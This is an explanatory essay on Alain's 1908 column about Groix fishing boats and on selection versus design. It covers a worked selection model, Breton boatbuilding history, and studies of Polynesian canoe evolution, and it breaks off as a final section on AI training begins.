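# Alain's "the sea shapes the boats": how selection can mimic design

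## What Alain wrote about the boats of Groix

"The sea shapes the boats" is shorthand for an argument about how useful things can arise without anyone designing them. The French philosopher Alain made it in a 1908 newspaper column about the fishing boats of Groix, an island off the south coast of Brittany. The boats were superb, but according to Alain, their builders had no theory of hulls and simply copied older boats. Bad boats sank and so could not be copied, and over many rounds of copying the hulls improved. This is an example of selection, a process in which some variants survive longer or leave more copies than others because of their traits, with no need for foresight. Alain contrasts it with what we would call intentional design, which is making something for a purpose with some understanding of why it will work. Both processes produce objects that suit their use, so a person who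 sees only the finished boat may not be able to tell which process produced it.

Alain was the pen name of Émile Chartier (1868–1951), who taught philosophy for about forty years in French lycées, the state secondary schools. He taught in Lorient, the port that faces Groix, and later in Rouen and Paris. The political quarrels of the Dreyfus years drew him into journalism, and from 16 February 1906 he wrote a daily column for *La Dépêche de Rouen* under the title *Propos d'un Normand*. He had written 3,098 columns when he stopped on 1 September 1914 and enlisted for the duration of the war. He called each one a propos, roughly a "remark", and built it as a short essay on one concrete observation. *On the jetty at Dieppe*, for example, in the English version of the Association des Amis d'Alain, opens with a man fishing for seagulls with a baited hook on a long floating line.

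*Les Propos d'Alain* (1920), a two-volume selection of Alain's columns, includes about one in ten. The column on boats is number XXXVIII in the first volume (pages 60–61), where it has no date. Gallimard reprinted it in 1956 in *Propos d'un Normand* (pages 41–42). The year 1908 comes from the reference Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich gave when they quoted the passage in their 2008 study of Polynesian canoes.

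### The column from start to finish

Alain begins with an engineer's opinion that the best-designed battleship is a monster beside the decked boats the men of Groix use for deep-sea fishing, because the curve, slope and thickness of their hulls are everywhere what they ought to be. The French for "best-designed" is *le mieux dessiné*, and *dessiner* also means to draw, so the comparison already contrasts a ship that began as a drawing with boats that, on Alain's account, did not.

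Alain compares a good hull to the hexagonal cells people admire in a beehive, and thinks the two are much the same sort of achievement. In both the bee and the fisherman he finds no trace of reasoning or geometry, only "a stupid attachment to custom". The word "stupid" matters because, if the fishermen understood why their boats were good, their understanding could get the credit. Alain wants to show that custom is enough to explain both the progress and the perfection. He offers no observation of an actual boatbuilder, and how the yards that supplied Groix worked is a separate question.

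Every boat, Alain writes, is copied from another boat. The builders' science goes no further than copying what exists and doing what people have always done. Alain proposes to reason about this "in the manner of Darwin". A very badly made boat will sink after one or two fishing campaigns, so nobody will ever copy it. People copy the old hulls that have withstood everything. Most of the time, he says, such a hull is the most perfect of all, by which he means the one best suited to the use people make of it. A hull's age is the only evidence of this that the builders need. Alain calls the method groping and blind, but says that it will lead to ever greater perfection.

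Alain anticipates the objection that luck also decides which boats return. A mediocre boat may escape the gales and serve as a bad model, and a well-built one may strike a reef. He accepts both cases but replies that if a hundred thousand boats of every make were thrown to the waves, hardly any of the bad ones and almost all of the good ones would come back. It would take a miracle, he says, for the best boats always to be the ones that sink. Groix never had a hundred thousand boats, and "almost all" overstates how many good ones would survive. But for the argument to get started, good boats only have to come back more often than bad ones.

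Alain then reaches the conclusion for which people remember the column. One can say "in all rigour", he writes, that the sea itself fashions the boats, choosing those that suit and destroying the others. His next sentence is more guarded. Since builders copy the new boats from the ones that return, the Ocean chooses again, "so to speak", an elite within that elite, and this happens thousands of times over. Each advance is too small to notice. The craftsman keeps copying and saying that nobody should change the shape of boats, and Alain claims that progress results precisely from this attachment to routine. He does not explain why, but one reason is that a builder who redrew the hull each time would lose whatever improvements had come from earlier selection. He also does not say how the copies come to differ from their models, though without differences there would be nothing to select. He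 closes with the fable of the tortoise and the hare, in which instinct is the tortoise and science is the hare it overtakes.

English readers mostly know three fragments of what Alain wrote: the sentence on copying, the lines on Darwin and the badly made boat, and the sentence on the sea. Rogers and Ehrlich quoted them in 2008, and the quotation page *Émile Chartier* repeats the passage from their paper, ellipses included. The passage omits the engineer, the bees and the whole discussion of luck, so readers of the short version may raise an objection that Alain had already addressed.

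The more serious omission in the short version is the repetition. A single round of selection can remove the worst boats from a fleet, but it cannot produce a better hull than the best one already afloat. Alain's talk of ever greater perfection depends on the thousands of rounds in the omitted sentence. That sentence also contained his "so to speak", while the excerpt keeps "with complete rigor", so he sounds more confident about the sea's choosing than he was. The English even has "the sea *herself*", although *la mer* is only grammatically feminine.

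### Other columns in the 1920 volume

Alain had used the phrase "groping method" in number XXVII of the same volume, where he said what the method requires. An acquaintance remarks that recent work on antisepsis has vindicated two old household remedies, eau de Cologne and sugar burnt on a red-hot shovel, so evidently not all traditions are contemptible. Alain replies that they could hardly be, since they consist of accumulated experience. He argues that people are unlikely to keep repeating what daily experience contradicts, and that errors drop out, though very slowly. He credits groping with wheat-growing, sailing and the selective breeding of animals, all of which came long before there were specialists paid to look for true causes.

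But Alain trusts tradition only where experience can test it. People can say whatever they like about God or ghosts. They can also safely tell stories about miracles, such as the resurrections of Christ and Lazarus, because nobody can make the events happen again. Alain cannot see how errors in such matters could have been eliminated, so he gives tradition about them no weight. Applied to the boats, this means that copying improves only those features whose faults show up in use, a condition the column leaves unstated. Alain's distinction is probably too simple. He thinks a wholly false tradition is very unlikely wherever experience can test it, yet doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years. Because patients recover or die for many reasons, everyday experience may teach people very little about a practice even if it can be tested in principle.

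Two further columns attack the habit of explaining a well-formed thing by a plan. Number XXXVI is about ivy on a low wall. The lowest leaves are deeply cut, like hands with small palms and long thin fingers, the highest are uncut and resemble lilac leaves, and a single plant has every stage in between. Alain suggests that each leaf takes its shape from its position. Near the ground the light arrives in thin rays and the leaf spreads thin fingers; at the top it has light and air on all sides. He objects that the usual explanation, a plan inside the living thing that acts like an "invisible architect" (the physiologist Claude Bernard's phrase), explains nothing, since the bud would have to know beforehand what it was to become. For Alain, the surroundings, including the plant as it already stands, are "perhaps the only architect".

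The ivy example is dated as botany. Ivy has a juvenile climbing form with lobed leaves and an adult flowering form with plain ones, and a cutting from an adult branch will go on producing plain leaves close to the ground. The process also differs from the one at sea, because a single plant responds to where it is, and its leaves are not copied from leaves that survived. Alain ends the column with a dispute about roofs that is closer to the boat example. The historian says that Normans have pointed roofs because their ancestors had them, and the geographer says it is because Normandy gets a lot of rain. Alain sides with the geographer. Both explanations apply in the boat column, since builders copy earlier boats and the weather determines which boats survive to be copied.

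In number XXXVII, Alain describes a silkworm that swings its large head as it spins its cocoon, as if measuring before it fixes each thread. He thinks this credits the worm with too much. The worm secretes a liquid that dries into thread, and whichever way it moves, the thread catches on a twig. Because it moves slowly, it soon finds itself inside a light web. It looks for a way out, mostly towards the remaining daylight, and lays down more thread as it goes. The resulting cocoon is very regular, and the worm falls asleep because it is a prisoner. "You explained its industry by an end; but I see the causes," Alain tells the reader. He then criticizes generals who make their plan after the victory. They say they did what they wanted, but he suspects they came to want it only because they had done it.

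This may explain how one worm makes one cocoon, but it leaves open why some animals' blind fumbling happens to produce such a useful shelter. The boat column is more helpful on that question, because it describes a history in which the fumblers with worse results left no successors.

Alain wrote these columns months or even years apart, as the occasion and his mood suggested, and left his editors to choose among them and group the ones that seemed to answer each other. Their arrangement shows how seriously he took Darwin. Two columns after the one on boats, he describes rereading Darwin with admiration and advises everyone to learn an idea from the person who invented it. The column in between, number XXXIX, is about the pests of the Burgundy vineyards. As the vines spread, they feed their enemies, which multiply, kill the vines and then starve. The slopes then fill again from whatever plot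 is left. Alain says that plot will always be the best one, so the insects work at improving the wine without suspecting it. His own evidence is a little awkward, because in the sixteenth-century episode that prompted the column, the surviving plot was one at Vougeot that monks had managed to save.

### Canguilhem's reading

Georges Canguilhem (1904–1995), a philosopher and historian of the life sciences, put the column to philosophical use. He studied under Alain at the lycée Henri-IV in Paris from 1921 to 1924, according to a French *Introduction* (2026) to his work. In *Machine and Organism*, Canguilhem (1952) argues that machines are not always applications of existing knowledge. People built machines well before they understood physics. The steam engine, for example, grew out of the old practical problem of pumping water out of mines. He also borrows Kant's example of the anatomist Petrus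 Camper, who could describe exactly how to make the best shoe but could not make one. Canguilhem concludes that tool-making is an activity of living things before it is an exercise of the intellect.

Canguilhem mentions Alain in a note to a passage on German theories of invention. He credits Alain with having "outlined a Darwinian interpretation of technical constructions" in what he considers a fine remark, citing the page of the boat column, and he finds the columns before and after it very pertinent too. He adds that the same idea appears in Alain's *Système des beaux-arts*, in the passages on violins, furniture and country houses. In the main text, he names an earlier writer, Alard Du Bois-Reymond, who applied variation and natural selection to inventions in a 1906 book, two years before the date usually given for Alain's column.

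*From technique to normativity* (Sfara 2023) reports that Canguilhem was more critical of his teacher in an unpublished manuscript of 1947–48, where he complains that Alain wavers between two accounts of making. In the "intellectualist" account, which Alain applies to industry, the idea comes first and governs the work. In the "biological" account, the creation of tools is a special case of the origin of species. Canguilhem thought Alain wavered because he had never questioned what Descartes taught about knowledge and action. The boat column alone gives little support to this criticism, because it includes a battleship as well as fishing boats, and Alain may have held that people make some things in one way and some in the other.

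The "biological" account itself contains a loose comparison. Canguilhem, as Sfara presents him, puts the violin beside the fishing boat. The violin gets its shape from many practical attempts and from the small obstacles that arise in the making, but the violin maker meets those obstacles himself and changes what he does. The builder in Alain's column never has to notice anything, because the correction takes place at sea.

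## How copying the survivors improves a boat, and when it fails

Four conditions must hold for the correction to take place at sea. The boats must differ from one another. New boats must resemble the boats their builders copied. Some kinds of boat must sink more often than others because of their build, and the cycle must repeat. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed the first three as general conditions for evolution by natural selection, and they can hold for boats as well as animals.

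If boats did not vary, storms would shrink the fleet without changing its average quality. If builders did not copy the survivors, any gain would disappear as the good hulls rotted. Unequal losses determine which designs become more common, and repetition turns a small difference in losses into a large difference in the fleet.

Suppose a fleet of 100 boats has ten sound ones and ninety poor ones. Each season 2% of the sound boats and 20% of the poor ones sink. The owners can't tell the two kinds apart, so they replace each lost boat with an exact copy of a survivor picked at random. On average, 9.8 sound boats and 72 poor ones survive the first season, so about 12% of the survivors are sound, up from 10%. Copying at random keeps that share the same, on average, as the owners rebuild the fleet.

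The ratio of sound boats to poor ones starts at 1 to 9 and is multiplied by 0.98/0.80 = 1.225 each season. After 22 seasons it is nearly 10 to 1.

| Seasons completed | Sound boats in the fleet | Expected losses next season, per 100 boats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18.2 |
| 1 | 12% | 17.8 |
| 5 | 23% | 15.8 |
| 11 | 51% | 10.8 |
| 22 | 91% | 3.7 |

The builders contribute to this improvement only by copying the surviving boats faithfully. The change is slow at first, about two percentage points in the first season, then reaches five points a season around the middle and slows again.

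### The Price equation

An equation that George Price derived for evolutionary biology shows why. It gives the change in the average value of a trait from one round to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in one boat. If sound boats count as 1 and poor boats as 0, the average z̄ is the share of the fleet that is sound, and Δz̄ is the change in that share. A boat's fitness, w, is the number of boats in the next fleet that descend from it, including the boat itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average fitness. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more successors, so the first term is the effect of selection. In the second term, Δz is the average difference in the trait between a boat and its successors, and E means the average over the whole fleet. This term measures the effect of copying on the trait.

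For the first season, we can use the survival rates, 0.98 and 0.80, as w, because dividing by the average cancels the difference in scale. The average is 0.818. With two kinds of boat, the covariance is the sound share times the poor share times the gap in survival, or 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.18 = 0.0162. Dividing by 0.818 gives 0.0198. The copies are exact, so the second term is zero, and the sound share rises from 10% to 11.98%, as before. The product of the two shares is largest when the fleet is half sound and half poor, so the sound share changes fastest in the middle seasons.

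Copying does not have to be very accurate. Even if half the copies of sound boats turned out poor, making the second term negative, the fleet would still settle at about 89% sound. A sound hull can serve as a model for decades, which leaves plenty of time to make up for botched copies.

### Luck and the size of the fleet

Alain relied on large numbers to cancel out luck. With one boat of each kind at the same loss rates, only the good one returns in 19.6% of seasons (0.98 × 0.20) and only the bad one in 1.6% (0.02 × 0.80). Both return in 78.4% and neither in 0.4%, so in most seasons the builder learns nothing about which design is better. When only one boat returns, it is the good one more than 90% of the time, which supports Alain on the direction of the effect. But a village that owned just these two boats, and replaced the first loss with a copy of the other, would be left with only the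 bad design about 7% of the time, and could not recover the good one by copying survivors.

If Alain's hundred thousand boats are half good and half bad, about 49,000 good ones and 40,000 bad ones return, and chance shifts either figure by only a hundred or so. The comparison is now extremely reliable, but 40,000 is many more than "hardly any". Most of the bad boats sink only after repeated exposure to the sea. After ten seasons, 82% of the original good boats would still be afloat, compared with 11% of the bad ones.

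The builders' preference for old hulls makes no difference in the example, though the argument so far seems to justify it. If copies are exact, a new boat is as good a bet as an old one, because the boats it descends from have survived the same seasons. Age is informative when copying sometimes goes wrong, because an old hull has itself been tested at sea.

In a small fleet, drift (change due to chance) can outweigh a modest advantage. Suppose ten boats are evenly divided between a design that loses 2% a season and one that loses 3%, and that they sink one at a time. The worse design takes over the whole fleet about one time in nine. With a hundred boats, the chance is below one in a hundred million. But even a large fleet gives little protection to a new design, which starts as a single boat. If the new hull halves the risk of sinking, from 2% to 1%, it still dies out about half the time.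 Alain thought each advance was too small to notice, and chance most easily wipes out advances of that size.

All these figures assume that each boat's risk is independent of the others', but storms strike many boats at once. Perrin, in a 2012 history of tuna fishing in southern Brittany, reports that the storm of 18–20 September 1930 took five Groix boats with all hands and left 78 others needing repairs. If the five were in the same waters, their loss is closer to one trial than to five. Some losses also have little to do with hull design. German submarines, for example, sank 29 tuna boats from the Breton ports between 1916 and 1918.

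### Where new designs come from

The more serious gap in the column is that exact copying can only spread the best design already in the fleet, however often the cycle repeats. In the example, improvement stops once every boat is sound, even though 2% of them still sink each season. The Price equation gives the same result. If z is the survival rate, the first term becomes the variance in survival divided by the average, which is related to Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of natural selection. Once the boats are all alike, the variance is zero and there is no further improvement.

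For boats to keep getting closer to perfection, as Alain claims, new differences between them must keep appearing, and he names no source for these differences. Some could arise by accident, since no two oak trunks have the same curve and carpenters who judge by eye are imprecise. Builders could introduce others deliberately. Selection acts on both kinds in the same way. But a deliberate change may reflect some understanding of hulls, and then the builder deserves part of the credit that Alain gives to the sea.

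### Other limits

Selection also spreads features that don't help a boat survive. If the ten sound boats in the example all happened to have blue rails, blue rails would rise from 10% to 91% of the fleet along with the good hulls. A builder who copied everything couldn't tell which features had mattered.

Gradual improvement can also get stuck. Every small change to a hull or rig may make the boat worse, even if a large change to several parts together would make it better. A three-masted boat balances its sails around all three masts, so moving one mast a little may spoil the balance even if a two-masted design would be better. Builders who copy with only small errors will therefore tend to keep the three-masted design.

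Survival is also evidence of how well a boat suited past conditions. If the fishing grounds or the catch changed so that the poor hulls in the example became the sound ones, reversing the 22 seasons of progress would take about as long. If every boat were alike, the fleet could not adapt until somebody built a different one.

Alain leaves out the crews who die while the builders learn something none of them could state. Over those 22 seasons, a fleet of 100 boats loses about 247, while a fleet of sound boats would lose 44. Perrin puts the crew lost with each tuna boat at five or six. At five men a boat, if nobody escaped, the extra 200 or so sinkings would kill about a thousand men.

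### How Groix got its boats

The men of Groix ordered their deep-sea boats from elsewhere because the island had no yard for them. Perrin's map of the decked boats ordered between 1860 and 1894 shows 150 from Les Sables-d'Olonne, well to the south in the Vendée, 46 from Le Palais on Belle-Île and 30 from Royan. This continued up to the time of the column. In an account of the island carpenter Henri Yvon, the Société des Amis du musée de Groix (2009) mentions the *Tony*, built at Les Sables in 1895, and the *Cormoran*, built on Belle-Île in 1907. Yvon, who set up shop on Groix after the First World War, repaired the big boats but built only their tenders and small inshore craft. So the people who watched the boats come home were customers, and what they learned reached the builders through their orders.

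Breton yards relied heavily on copying. At the start of the twentieth century, they built very few boats from plans, apart from coasters and some yachts, according to the Ministère de la Culture's inventory of the craft, *L'art de la charpenterie de marine en Bretagne*. Plans became compulsory in 1930. For a new shape, the master carpenter carved a half-model, a miniature of one side of the hull, from a stack of thin boards pegged together. He then took the boards apart and traced their edges to get the hull's curves at successive heights. Le Conquet's *Chantiers navals au XXe 2* (2022) describes Gilles Miriel, who took over a yard there in 1953, still designing crab and lobster boats from half-models, as his predecessor had.

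But a yard rarely made a new half-model for each order. It reused its templates, the full-size patterns for the ribs, which fathers often left to their sons. This is close to Alain's picture of one boat copied from another, but it includes a source of variation, which his argument lacks. The carpenter altered the templates slightly, or set them closer together or further apart along the keel, to make a fuller or slimmer boat that suited the client. The Ministère de la Culture describes a succession of "empirical" modifications and improvements. Carpenters varied the boats at least partly on purpose, even where nobody had a theory of hulls.

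The builders also used geometry, but only one or two carpenters in a yard knew how to draw out the lines, and they guarded the knowledge. There are stories of master carpenters hiding from their own men to work out the bevels, the changing angles at which the ribs meet the planks. A visitor could easily have concluded, as Alain did, that no geometry was involved. However, this evidence is about Brittany, and Groix's largest supplier of boats was in the Vendée. The builders at Les Sables may have had more formal knowledge. The Société des Amis du musée de Groix cites René Durand, who knew them and attributed the quality of some of their work partly to a school in Rochefort that they were said to have attended.

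The boats also changed faster than the column suggests. In the 1860s and 1870s, crews from Groix fished from decked *chaloupes*, three-masted luggers that sailed poorly into the wind and needed a large crew to handle the sails. When the sardine fishery went into crisis around 1880, the islanders turned increasingly to albacore tuna, which they caught on trailing lures that work best at five or six knots. The chaloupes could not keep up even five knots for long. Between 1878 and 1886 the owners tried eleven schooner-rigged vessels, one with a steam engine, and Perrin counts the trial as a failure. From 1883 they adopted the *dundee*, a boat with a tall mainmast and a small mast at the stern. The name is a corruption of the English "dandy", a rig that had appeared at Gosport in Hampshire around 1847.

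Groix acquired 61 chaloupes in the 1880s but only two in the 1890s. The first dundees had a rounded stern, influenced by the older type, which is the sort of copying Alain had in mind. In 1892 the builders changed to an overhanging stern with a flat end, which they kept. The boats Alain admired in 1908 were probably dundees, whose final form was then sixteen years old. That was too short a time for thousands of rounds of selection on that design, though parts of the hull may have had a much longer history.

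The dundee displaced the chaloupe in about ten seasons, and sinkings were probably too rare to drive so quick a change. Perrin counts 24 Groix tuna boats lost with all hands in storms between 1896 and 1938. If the fleet averaged 200 boats (211 put to sea in 1931), that is roughly three in a thousand each season. Suppose half the fleet was of a poor design and all the losses fell on that half. The ratio of good boats to poor ones would then grow by about 0.6% a season and take more than a century to double. The count leaves out wrecks whose crews escaped, but even with five times as many losses, the ratio would take more than twenty seasons to double.

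Owners could see which boats kept up their speed and needed fewer hands, and order accordingly without waiting for the others to sink. The yards competed for those orders. Perrin credits the builders of Le Palais with boats that were cheaper than those from Les Sables, or performed better for the same price.

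## The test on Polynesian canoes

Long voyages in Polynesia were probably much deadlier than tuna fishing off Brittany. Some simulations suggest that about half the people who set out may have died, and hypothermia was a danger even in the tropics. If the sea has ever selected boats strongly enough to leave a trace, it may have done so there. The Stanford biologists Rogers and Ehrlich looked for such a trace in the design of canoes in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (2008).

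Some critics had argued that a scientific theory of cultural evolution was impossible because human beliefs and behaviour follow no predictable patterns. Rogers and Ehrlich tested one prediction of evolutionary theory, that traits that affect people's survival should change at a different rate from traits that don't. If the rates were the same, they wrote, it would be hard to argue that systematic evolutionary processes were at work.

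Rogers and Ehrlich settled on canoes after having trouble finding suitable traits, and learned of Alain's column only afterward; they introduce it with the words "We have since learned". Rogers's translation of the fragments they quote soon spread without the rest of the paper. Human Macroecology's *Natural selection and culture* (2008), a blog post from the week of publication, repeated the passage. The fragments don't mention Groix, and some readers have taken them for an observation about Polynesian boats. Discover's *Natural Selection Helped Indonesians Find the Perfect Canoe* similarly misidentifies the islanders in the study, who were Polynesian.

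### From canoes to numbers

Polynesia suits this kind of comparison because a single cultural group began to settle it some 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, and its descendants formed related societies in relative isolation. Rogers and Ehrlich compared ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji, the likely starting point of the settlement. They took their data from *Canoes of Oceania*, a three-volume survey that Alfred Haddon and James Hornell published in 1936–38. Haddon and Hornell worked from the records of early European explorers and from canoes and models in museums. Rogers and Ehrlich used only the designs classed as traditional in the survey, leaving out those with later Asian or European influence.

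For each island group, Rogers and Ehrlich recorded whether each feature was present. They dropped 18 features that largely duplicated others, which left 134. Of these, 96 were functional traits, meaning features that may affect whether a boat's occupants survive a voyage. They include the lashings that hold the outrigger (a float at the side that keeps a narrow canoe from capsizing) and the planks sewn on to raise the sides of the hull. The other 38 were symbolic traits, meaning aesthetic, social or spiritual decorations such as shell inlay and carved figureheads. Rogers and Ehrlich presumed that these had no effect on survival.

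They then measured how much each pair of island groups differed, using the Jaccard distance. This is the number of traits found in only one of the two groups, divided by the number found in at least one. Suppose one group's canoes have traits A, B, C and D, and another's have C, D and E. Three of the five traits (A, B and E) occur in only one group, so the distance is 3/5, or 0.6. Identical canoes have a distance of 0, and canoes with no traits in common have a distance of 1.

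Traits that both groups lack don't count. Adding ten traits that neither group used would leave the distance at 0.6, whereas a measure that counted shared absences as agreement would fall to 3/15, or 0.2. Rogers and Ehrlich ignored shared absences because these often reflect changes that never took place between the two groups.

Eleven island groups make 55 pairs, and each pair has one distance for functional traits and another for symbolic traits. Both kinds of trait had the same time to diverge, so Rogers and Ehrlich took a larger distance as a sign of faster change.

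### The results

The two sets of distances were uncorrelated (r = 0.00108, P = 0.5029). Island groups with similar hulls and outriggers were no more likely than others to have similar decorations.

The functional traits differed less between island groups than the symbolic ones. Rogers and Ehrlich first checked this with a sign test, which counts how many pairs of groups differed more in one kind of trait than the other and calculates the probability that coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven. The P value was about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a split of 48 to 7 among the 55 pairs.

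They distrusted this tiny value because the pairs are not independent. Each island group belongs to ten pairs, so one group with unusual decorations can distort ten comparisons at once. They therefore ran a randomisation that kept the structure of the data. They shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" among the 134 traits 10,000 times, always keeping 96 of one and 38 of the other, and recalculated all the distances each time. Only 56 of the shuffles produced a difference as extreme as the real one, which gives a P value of 0.0056.

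That is more than 400,000 times the P value from the sign test, but chance alone would still rarely produce such a result. The new value may still be somewhat too low, because Rogers and Ehrlich removed duplicates only among traits with a correlation of about 0.7 or more, so more weakly correlated traits still count as separate evidence.

### What slow change can show

Rogers and Ehrlich attribute the slower change of functional traits to purifying selection, which removes harmful novelties. Biologists find the same pattern in genes. Proteins that matter more to survival tend to evolve more slowly, because most changes to them do harm. Similarly, a new kind of canoe lashing might fail at sea, while builders who kept the old kind would go on making canoes.

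This fits only part of Alain's argument, because purifying selection can eliminate bad boats indefinitely without improving the good ones. To detect improvement, researchers would need canoes of different dates and some measure of how well they sailed, but Rogers and Ehrlich had only a list of features from each island group. They also suggest that people may have chosen changes carefully to make the canoes work better, which is very different from Alain's "stupid attachment to custom".

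Rogers and Ehrlich would also have counted faster change as a sign of selection. When many new variants are useful, selection spreads them and speeds up change, as it seems to have done with the venom of some sea snails. They therefore predicted that the rates would differ, but not which would be faster. They cite an earlier hypothesis, partly from a 2005 article that Ehrlich wrote with Simon Levin, that traits tested against the environment would change faster. Only equal rates would have counted against their prediction, and two very different kinds of trait could easily change at different rates for reasons unrelated to survival. The psychologist John Skoyles criticised the study in a letter to the same journal. In *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, Beheim and Bell (2011) sum up the criticism by saying that the difference fits any number of random or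 directional processes, only a few of which involve selection.

It is also unclear whether the functional traits were changing unusually slowly or the decorations unusually fast. To show that selection slowed the functional traits, one needs to know how fast they would have changed without it. The decorations can supply that baseline only if they were changing by chance, but Rogers and Ehrlich think islanders may have changed them deliberately to distinguish one society from another. *The cultural canoe* (2008), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, argues that decorations mark people as members of a group and so earn them help from other members. Social life may therefore select decorations just as the sea selects hulls. The post compares this to sexual selection, the process that produced the peacock's tail. If the decorations were changing unusually fast, the hulls would seem to change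 slowly even if their rate of change was ordinary.

The result may also depend on how finely the researchers divided the traits. Suppose canoe builders on two islands carve different figures on their prows. The islands match if "carved figurehead" counts as one trait, but differ on two traits if each figure is counted separately. Shuffling the labels can't correct for this, because the shuffled data contain the same divisions.

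Rogers and Ehrlich sorted the traits by effects that nobody measured. They say that the shape of the outrigger's booms and the method of lashing may have suited particular waves or only reflected the materials at hand, and that the knowledge is lost. Some features that look symbolic may have mattered to survival. They note that a distinctive canoe profile may have helped people identify a party from far away during war.

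### Drowned crews or observant builders

Even if the functional traits were under selection, it need not have worked through sinkings. The archaeologist Stephen Shennan raised this objection in *Canoes and cultural evolution*, a commentary in the same issue. He explains that people with bad canoes may have drowned more often, so that their designs disappeared with them, while communities with better canoes survived and settled new islands. Alternatively, people may have watched how different canoes performed and copied the ones that seemed to work better. Shennan calls this second process results bias, and it can eliminate a bad design without anyone drowning.

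Rogers and Ehrlich had partly allowed for this. They wrote that people would have been careful to keep effective designs and that these choices would have worked in the same direction as natural selection. They also included poor fishing yields among the possible consequences of a bad canoe. But because both processes favour the same canoes, a list of surviving features cannot show how much each process contributed.

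Shennan suggested that speed might distinguish results bias, or copying what works, from selection through the drowning of people who used bad canoes, since copying could be far faster. By that test, the dundee's rapid spread on Groix points to results bias. The test can't be applied to the Polynesian canoes because the data have no dates. Shennan also pointed out that experiments could in principle test whether the favoured features made canoes work better.

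Results bias creates a further problem when people copy from other islands. Gray, Bryant and Greenhill (2010), in *On the shape and fabric of human history*, give the example of the *drua*, a large double-hulled canoe that Fijians used in the late eighteenth century. Its design and handling came from Tonga and Uvea, and its rig from Micronesia. In Fiji's Lau Islands, the builders were the Lemaki, a clan of Tongan and Samoan specialists known for making nearly watertight joints between planks. Islanders also traded finished canoes.

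Borrowing makes island groups more alike, and the Jaccard distance does not distinguish a feature that spread last century from one that both groups have kept for two thousand years. If islanders readily borrowed useful features but kept their own decorations, the functional distances would be smaller even if hulls changed often. This is perhaps the most serious difficulty for the 2008 interpretation, because it would explain the main result without slow change.

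### Ancestry and environment

Two later analyses of the same data reached different conclusions about how much the canoes reveal about ancestry. Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009), in *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, tried to reconstruct the settlement of Polynesia from canoe traits alone. They inferred that Fiji was the ancestral region, along with a sequence of cultural origins for the other societies. They also found signs of migration, exchange between islands and a serial founder effect, in which each new settlement starts with only some of the previous one's variety, so variety declines along the route.

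The functional traits gave stronger results than the symbolic ones. This is a little surprising, since archaeologists had suggested that style should be the better guide to ancestry. Unrelated peoples can develop similar useful features wherever conditions are similar. But if functional traits did change slowly, they might have preserved old resemblances for longer.

Gray and colleagues tested the claim by building a family tree of the 11 societies from their languages and calculating how well each canoe trait fitted it. Scores closer to zero mean a better fit. Basic vocabulary averaged −2.89, symbolic traits −6.13 and functional traits −6.64, while randomly shuffled canoe data averaged −6.30. Neither kind of canoe trait fitted the tree much better than shuffled data, and functional traits fitted slightly worse than symbolic ones. Gray and colleagues attribute this to borrowing.

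The two findings could both be true despite the tension between them. Designs could have spread from Fiji in a broad pattern that is still visible, even if later borrowing hid the exact line of descent. But the poor fit makes it harder to treat the canoes as lineages that underwent selection separately in different seas. It also offers another explanation for the lack of correlation between functional and symbolic traits. Shennan had thought that selection must have been strong enough to overwhelm the evidence of common descent, but if people borrowed hulls and decorations along different routes, the correlation could have disappeared without such strong selection.

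Beheim and Bell examined the role of the environment. They first merged or excluded traits on the basis of practical canoe design, which left 65: 19 for hulls, 16 for outriggers, nine for paddles, nine for sails and rigging, eight for double canoes and four for decoration. They then compared 27 statistical models that predicted which traits each island group would have. The models used different combinations of settlement history, trading contacts, island type and island area, except for two baseline models that used none of these.

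Models that combined cultural inheritance (settlement history, trading contacts or both) with environment did best. Across all 65 traits, four such models together received 99% of the statistical weight, a measure of relative support. The leading model, with 67%, used only settlement history and island type. For paddles and double canoes, models of cultural inheritance alone did at least as well, and the leading paddle model used both settlement history and trading contacts. No model explained the decorations convincingly, but there were only four decorative traits to explain.

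Beheim and Bell's results don't fit easily with the simple idea that good designs persist. When people settled high volcanic islands with reefs, many of the recorded canoe features disappeared. Hawaii has 24 of the 65 traits and New Zealand 23, compared with 34 for Fiji. Beheim and Bell suggest that better resources made some features unnecessary. In New Zealand, trees were so large that a single trunk could make a stable canoe, and the Māori eventually stopped building outriggers and double hulls. These losses don't rule out purifying selection, which preserves a feature only while it is useful, but they show that functional design could change considerably when conditions changed.

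The low counts in Hawaii and New Zealand also complicate the evidence for a serial founder effect. Both lie at the far end of the settlement route, where a founder effect would leave the fewest traits, but both also had large trees, which could explain the low counts instead. Beheim and Bell think that anthropologists interested in how designs moved across Polynesia may also have under-recorded designs unique to the last islands settled. They warn that this could affect every study based on these data.

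Beheim and Bell's own models may have missed some borrowing. Oral histories give strong evidence that a rig for sailing against the wind by swapping bow and stern spread from Fiji through already settled islands. Yet trading contacts added little to the models on average and were not notably important even for sails and rigging. Beheim and Bell suspect that their sample and coding are at fault. They did not measure rates of change or try to identify the process behind the patterns, so their analysis neither confirms nor refutes the 2008 result.

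More recent work has not settled the matter. In *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* (2024), Macdonald, Blanco-Portillo and colleagues accept that selection may have acted on the structural features of canoes but say that it is hard to separate from biases in what people copy. They also repeat the finding that neither structure nor decoration fits a genealogy. Marcus Feldman, who worked on the 2009 study, is a co-author.

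Their own tests use other traits, from databases covering more than a hundred societies that speak Austronesian languages, a family that includes the Polynesian languages. Social organisation and ways of getting food appeared to pass from parent to daughter societies more than religion did, but descent did not fully determine the variation in any of the three. Geography was a clear explanation for contact and conflict between societies.

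## How selection differs from design, and where AI training falls

A fleet of good boats can come from selection, design or a mixture of the two, and as in the canoe example, people can rarely tell which from the boats alone. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to change the boats or infer from them what their makers wanted.

### Foresight, understanding and aims

A naval architect can discard a design after working out from the drawing that the ship would capsize, but the sea can eliminate a hull only after somebody has built it and taken it out. An architect can also go straight from three masts to two without building the badly balanced boats in between. Foresight can still be wrong. The owners on Groix presumably expected their eleven schooner-rigged vessels to work.

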